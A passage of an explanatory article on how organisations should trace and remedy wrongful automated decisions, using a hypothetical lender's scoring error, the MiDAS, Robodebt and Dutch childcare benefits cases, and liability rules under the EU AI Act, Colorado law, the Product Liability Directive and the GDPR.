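| Case and time | Limiting the search to 1 March to 16 May | It has to search every decision since launch |
| Input snapshot and processed inputs | Finding the people with a missing wage | All 22,000 people may be affected |
| Model and threshold versions | Recalculating under the rules in force that day | Later changes distort the result |
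| Output | Comparing the old score with the new one | It cannot tell whose result changed |
| Human action | Setting aside cases that a reviewer has already corrected | It may compensate someone twice |
| Notice | Checking which reasons each person received | It cannot withdraw false reasons |

The lender should also start recording the version of its own software, because the next error may not leave such an obvious mismatch.

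The lender had refused 350 of the 1,100 people. When it recalculates their scores with version 4.2 and the old cut-off of 620, 130 of them pass. Another 60 people got a loan but should have paid a lower interest rate. The other 220 refusals stand, though some of those applicants need a corrected notice because the original gave low income as the reason.

### Putting it right

The lender should write to all 410 people without waiting for them to complain. For the 130, the letter should admit the error, give the correct score and offer the loan on the original terms. Inviting them to apply again would be a poor remedy because it would make them repeat work that the lender had wasted.

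By October, many of them will have borrowed elsewhere. If the man with two jobs borrowed $10,000 at 19% a year instead of the lender's 13%, six months of extra interest has cost him about $300. The lender can pay him that and refinance the rest of the loan. Other losses are harder to measure, such as a job someone couldn't take because she couldn't buy a car. A fixed minimum payment would spare people from proving small losses.

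The error may also have had effects outside the lender. If the man applied to three other lenders and each checked his credit file, a scorecard that deducts five points per enquiry would score him 15 points lower. The lender can ask the credit bureau to remove only its own enquiry, so it should give him a letter explaining the other three. It also has to send corrected incomes to the vendor, which might otherwise train its next model on the wrong figures.

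### If the logs are gone

Now suppose the lender is in the EU and keeps its records for only the six-month minimum. On 1 October it has no records from before 1 April. From the surviving records it can identify 76 people it wrongly refused. It can estimate that it wrongly refused about 55 more in March, but it doesn't know who they are. If it had discovered the error in late November, it could not have identified anyone.

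The lender could recover part of the list from other sources. The email provider's log might show who received a refusal in March, which would be about 1,900 people. The lender could ask them all whether they had two jobs at the time, though many would ignore the message. If someone replies with two old payslips, the lender should accept the claim even if it cannot check the original decision, because it deleted the evidence.

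### Three failures of automated public decisions

Governments have had to do this work on a far larger scale.

| | MiDAS, Michigan | Robodebt, Australia | Childcare benefits, Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Fixed rules | Fixed rules | Strict legal rule, staff decisions and a self-learning risk model |
| People | About 40,000 | About 433,000 | 43,753 recognised by the end of 2025 |
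| From warning to halt | About four months after a federal lawsuit | Five years after internal legal advice | About two and a half years after an internal legal memo |
| Explanations given | Accusations with inadequate reasons | Letters asking people to disprove a debt | Little explanation; files with blacked-out pages |
| Repayment | About $21 million refunded; $20 million settlement approved in 2024 | Debts refunded or cancelled; A$475 million more due by the end of 2026 | Basic payments nearly complete; over 20,000 claims for further damage |

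The length of each delay depends on which warning counts as the first. For Robodebt, it is about three years if counted from the public criticism of late 2016.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS in October 2013, partly to detect fraud. Its fraud findings came from fixed rules, not machine learning. Employers reported wages quarterly, but people claimed benefits weekly. The system could spread a quarter's wages evenly over all its weeks, including weeks when the person had no work, and treat any excess over what the person had reported as undeclared income. It sent the person a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used, and could find that they had committed fraud if they didn't reply. The agency demanded repayment of the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and seized wages and tax refunds to collect the money.

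A union and several claimants sued in April 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automatic findings that August. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that the state auditor wanted the agency to better explain why it had accused people of fraud.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then had to reopen its old cases. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that it had reversed 47.5% of the cases it had reviewed so far that year. By the end of the review, the agency had found errors in 85% of about 40,200 fraud findings made by the software alone, and in 44% of about 22,600 in which an employee was involved. Human involvement had evidently helped, but not nearly enough to make the fraud findings reliable.

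The agency refunded about $21 million. People who had lost homes or gone bankrupt had to sue for anything beyond a refund, and Michigan's Supreme Court did not allow their claim until 2022. A judge approved a $20 million settlement for more than 3,000 people in January 2024, over eight years after the automatic findings stopped.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which also used fixed rules, made nearly the same arithmetical mistake. The government took a person's annual income from tax office records, divided it by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while on benefits for the rest of the year. Her average income is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would calculate that she had failed to report A$13,000 over her 13 fortnights on benefits.

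Someone told she owed a debt under Australia's Robodebt scheme could disprove it with payslips, if she still had them. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, the scheme looked for overpayments as far back as 2010–11. The government knew when it had paid her benefits, but it made her find evidence of when she had worked.

Government lawyers had advised in late 2014, before the scheme began, that using averages this way did not comply with the law. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the official inquiry's report, describes heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued the practice until November 2019. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that tribunals had also rejected income averaging in many individual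 cases. These decisions were not published, so they did little to help other people challenge theirs.

*Accountability and justice*, a 2022 Australian Senate committee report that called for the inquiry, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. The *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

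Refunding the debts was relatively simple because the government needed only a record of how it had calculated each one. In 2020 it reduced to zero all the debts it had calculated wholly or partly from averages, without working out what each person had really earned.

Compensation has taken much longer. The government paid about A$112 million under a settlement that a court approved in 2021. The inquiry then uncovered new evidence about what ministers and officials had known. The Federal Court of Australia set that settlement aside because of this evidence and approved a larger one in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people will share another A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each. The extra money shows how valuable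 internal memos can be as evidence, since decision records alone could not have shown that officials knew about the problem.

People had to register by 6 March 2026 to receive a share of the robodebt settlement, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). Most of those with debts apparently did not register. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* gives the end of 2026 as the target for payment.

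### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefits in advance and checked them later. Under its reading of the law, a parent who could not prove a small part of her costs could lose the whole year's benefit. A parent who had received €10,000 but failed to pay €100 of her own contribution might have to return all of it. Fraud teams also stopped benefits for whole groups of parents without assessing each family.

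Most of this came from a harsh rule and the people who applied it. But from 2013 the tax authority also used a self-learning model to choose which applications to check. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory.

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote that the authority had acted unlawfully and should compensate parents. Her managers did not follow her advice. The country's highest administrative court ended the all-or-nothing rule in October 2019. Palmen is now the state secretary in charge of compensation.

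*Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026), a progress report by the Dutch finance ministry, lists 69,577 applications and 43,753 recognised victims by the end of 2025. The minimum payment is €30,000 and the average was €40,418. About 14,740 of the recognised parents had failed a quick first check and were accepted only after a fuller review that used more information, including their own account. A lender that relied on a quick check of old cases might likewise miss a third of the people it owed.

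Parents can claim for further damage, such as a lost business. Palmen's July letter to parliament, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026), reports over 20,000 of these claims, with about 26,000 expected. One committee would have needed another 10 to 20 years to clear its queue, so the government is moving parents to faster routes and wants to finish by the end of 2027. The largest route closes about 300 claims a month and needs to reach 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026).

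Money can't repair all of the harm. Dagblad010's *Excuses aan uithuisgeplaatste kinderen toeslagen in januari* (2026) reports that more than 2,000 children from affected families were taken into care, and that officials are only now starting to reassess a limited number of those files.

### The argument over the Dutch letters

The government may also have paid many people it did not owe. Some parents qualified because the tax authority appeared to have stopped their benefits without first writing to them. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that records of such letters existed and that officials had refused to use them. According to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), NRC's sources believed that at least 20,000 parents were not victims. At €30,000 each, their payments would total at least €600 million.

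Palmen rejects the figure. She argues in her letter that the records show only that the authority sent a standard letter, not how the parent responded, and that parents often qualified for several reasons at once. She is right that nobody can calculate the number of wrong payments from the standard letters alone. But whether a parent had a chance to respond was part of the test, so those letters were relevant evidence, and government auditors found no reason to doubt their accuracy. The ministry uses them when a parent objects or goes to court.

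Palmen will not reopen settled cases or ask for money back, which is sensible after years of wrongful demands for repayment. The time to examine the letters was before the payments began. The lender should likewise decide what counts as proof before it pays anyone.

### Does the lesson about records still apply?

Anyone with the inputs could repeat the MiDAS and Robodebt calculations by hand, so checking past decisions did not require a stored model. The inputs had to be detailed, because a quarterly or annual total does not show what someone earned in a particular week. A lender's AI system can have the same problem if the lender stores an average income instead of each month's pay.

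If a decision used machine learning, its record also needs to include the model version and score. To find out whether nationality caused the Dutch model to select a particular family, an investigator would need the family's score and a way to recalculate it with a different nationality, which even a complete file of letters would not provide.

Better decision records would have made it faster and fairer to correct Robodebt's errors once somebody decided to do so. They probably would not have stopped Robodebt sooner, since the government had been told about the legal problem before the scheme started.

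### Corrective action under the AI Act

From December 2027, if a provider has reason to believe its high-risk system breaks the AI Act, Article 20 will require it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately. The provider will also have to inform its deployers. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider will have to investigate the cause with any deployer that reported the danger, and tell the authorities.

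Article 20 covers the product and does not mention decisions the system has already made. A vendor could comply by removing a discriminatory postcode factor, even if nobody reversed the refusals it had caused. The article would not help the man with two jobs either, because the vendor's system worked properly and the error was in the lender's own software.

### Colorado divides the fault

Colorado's statute divides fault between developer and deployer only in discrimination cases. Suppose a loan applicant wins $50,000 because a model discriminated against her, and the court finds the developer 60% at fault and the lender, as deployer, 40%. The developer owes $30,000 and the lender $20,000. The statute doesn't make either liable for the other's share, so if the developer goes bankrupt, she may lose $30,000 unless another law lets her collect it from the lender.

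The Colorado General Assembly also stopped the companies from shifting this liability by contract. A clause that makes the lender or the vendor pay for the other's own discriminatory acts is void. The main exception protects a vendor that supplied the required documents to a lender that then used the system for something else. Either company can still buy insurance. In *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight advise companies to review their AI contracts immediately.

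Because the clauses are void, records are more valuable to both companies. A lender that can prove which version it used, and that it followed the instructions, has a better chance of reducing its share. These provisions help the man with two jobs only if the error was discriminatory. Otherwise, he would have to rely on ordinary contract or consumer law.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

Directive 2024/2853 replaces the EU's 1985 rules on defective products. It covers products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving carelessness. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

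The directive deals directly with the difficulty of getting evidence. Once a claimant has presented enough to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm
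- the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use

Under the directive's recitals, the presumption that a product is defective if it breaks safety rules also covers products that lack legally required logging. If the product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the harm. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

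These rules could help a patient injured by faulty diagnostic software, but they offer very little to a refused borrower. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. The recitals exclude claims based on purely financial loss, such as the man's extra $300 in interest, and on privacy infringements or discrimination. The lender's software garbled his income, but he probably could not claim for corrupted data either, because the lender held that data for its business.

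The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have eased the burden of proof in other claims for damage caused by AI, including some discrimination claims. It withdrew the proposal in 2025.

Most claims over wrong refusals in the EU therefore have to rely on the GDPR. Article 82 covers financial loss and distress, but the claimant has to prove that an infringement caused actual damage. The man with two jobs could argue that the lender broke its duty to keep his data accurate. If several companies are responsible for damage from the same processing, each is liable to him for the whole amount and can recover the others' shares afterwards. This protects him better than a claimant in Colorado if a vendor goes bankrupt.

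If the lender has deleted his decision record, his case becomes harder. The GDPR does not require a court to presume that the missing evidence would have helped him. But it does require the lender to be able to demonstrate that it kept his data accurate, which may be difficult without the record.
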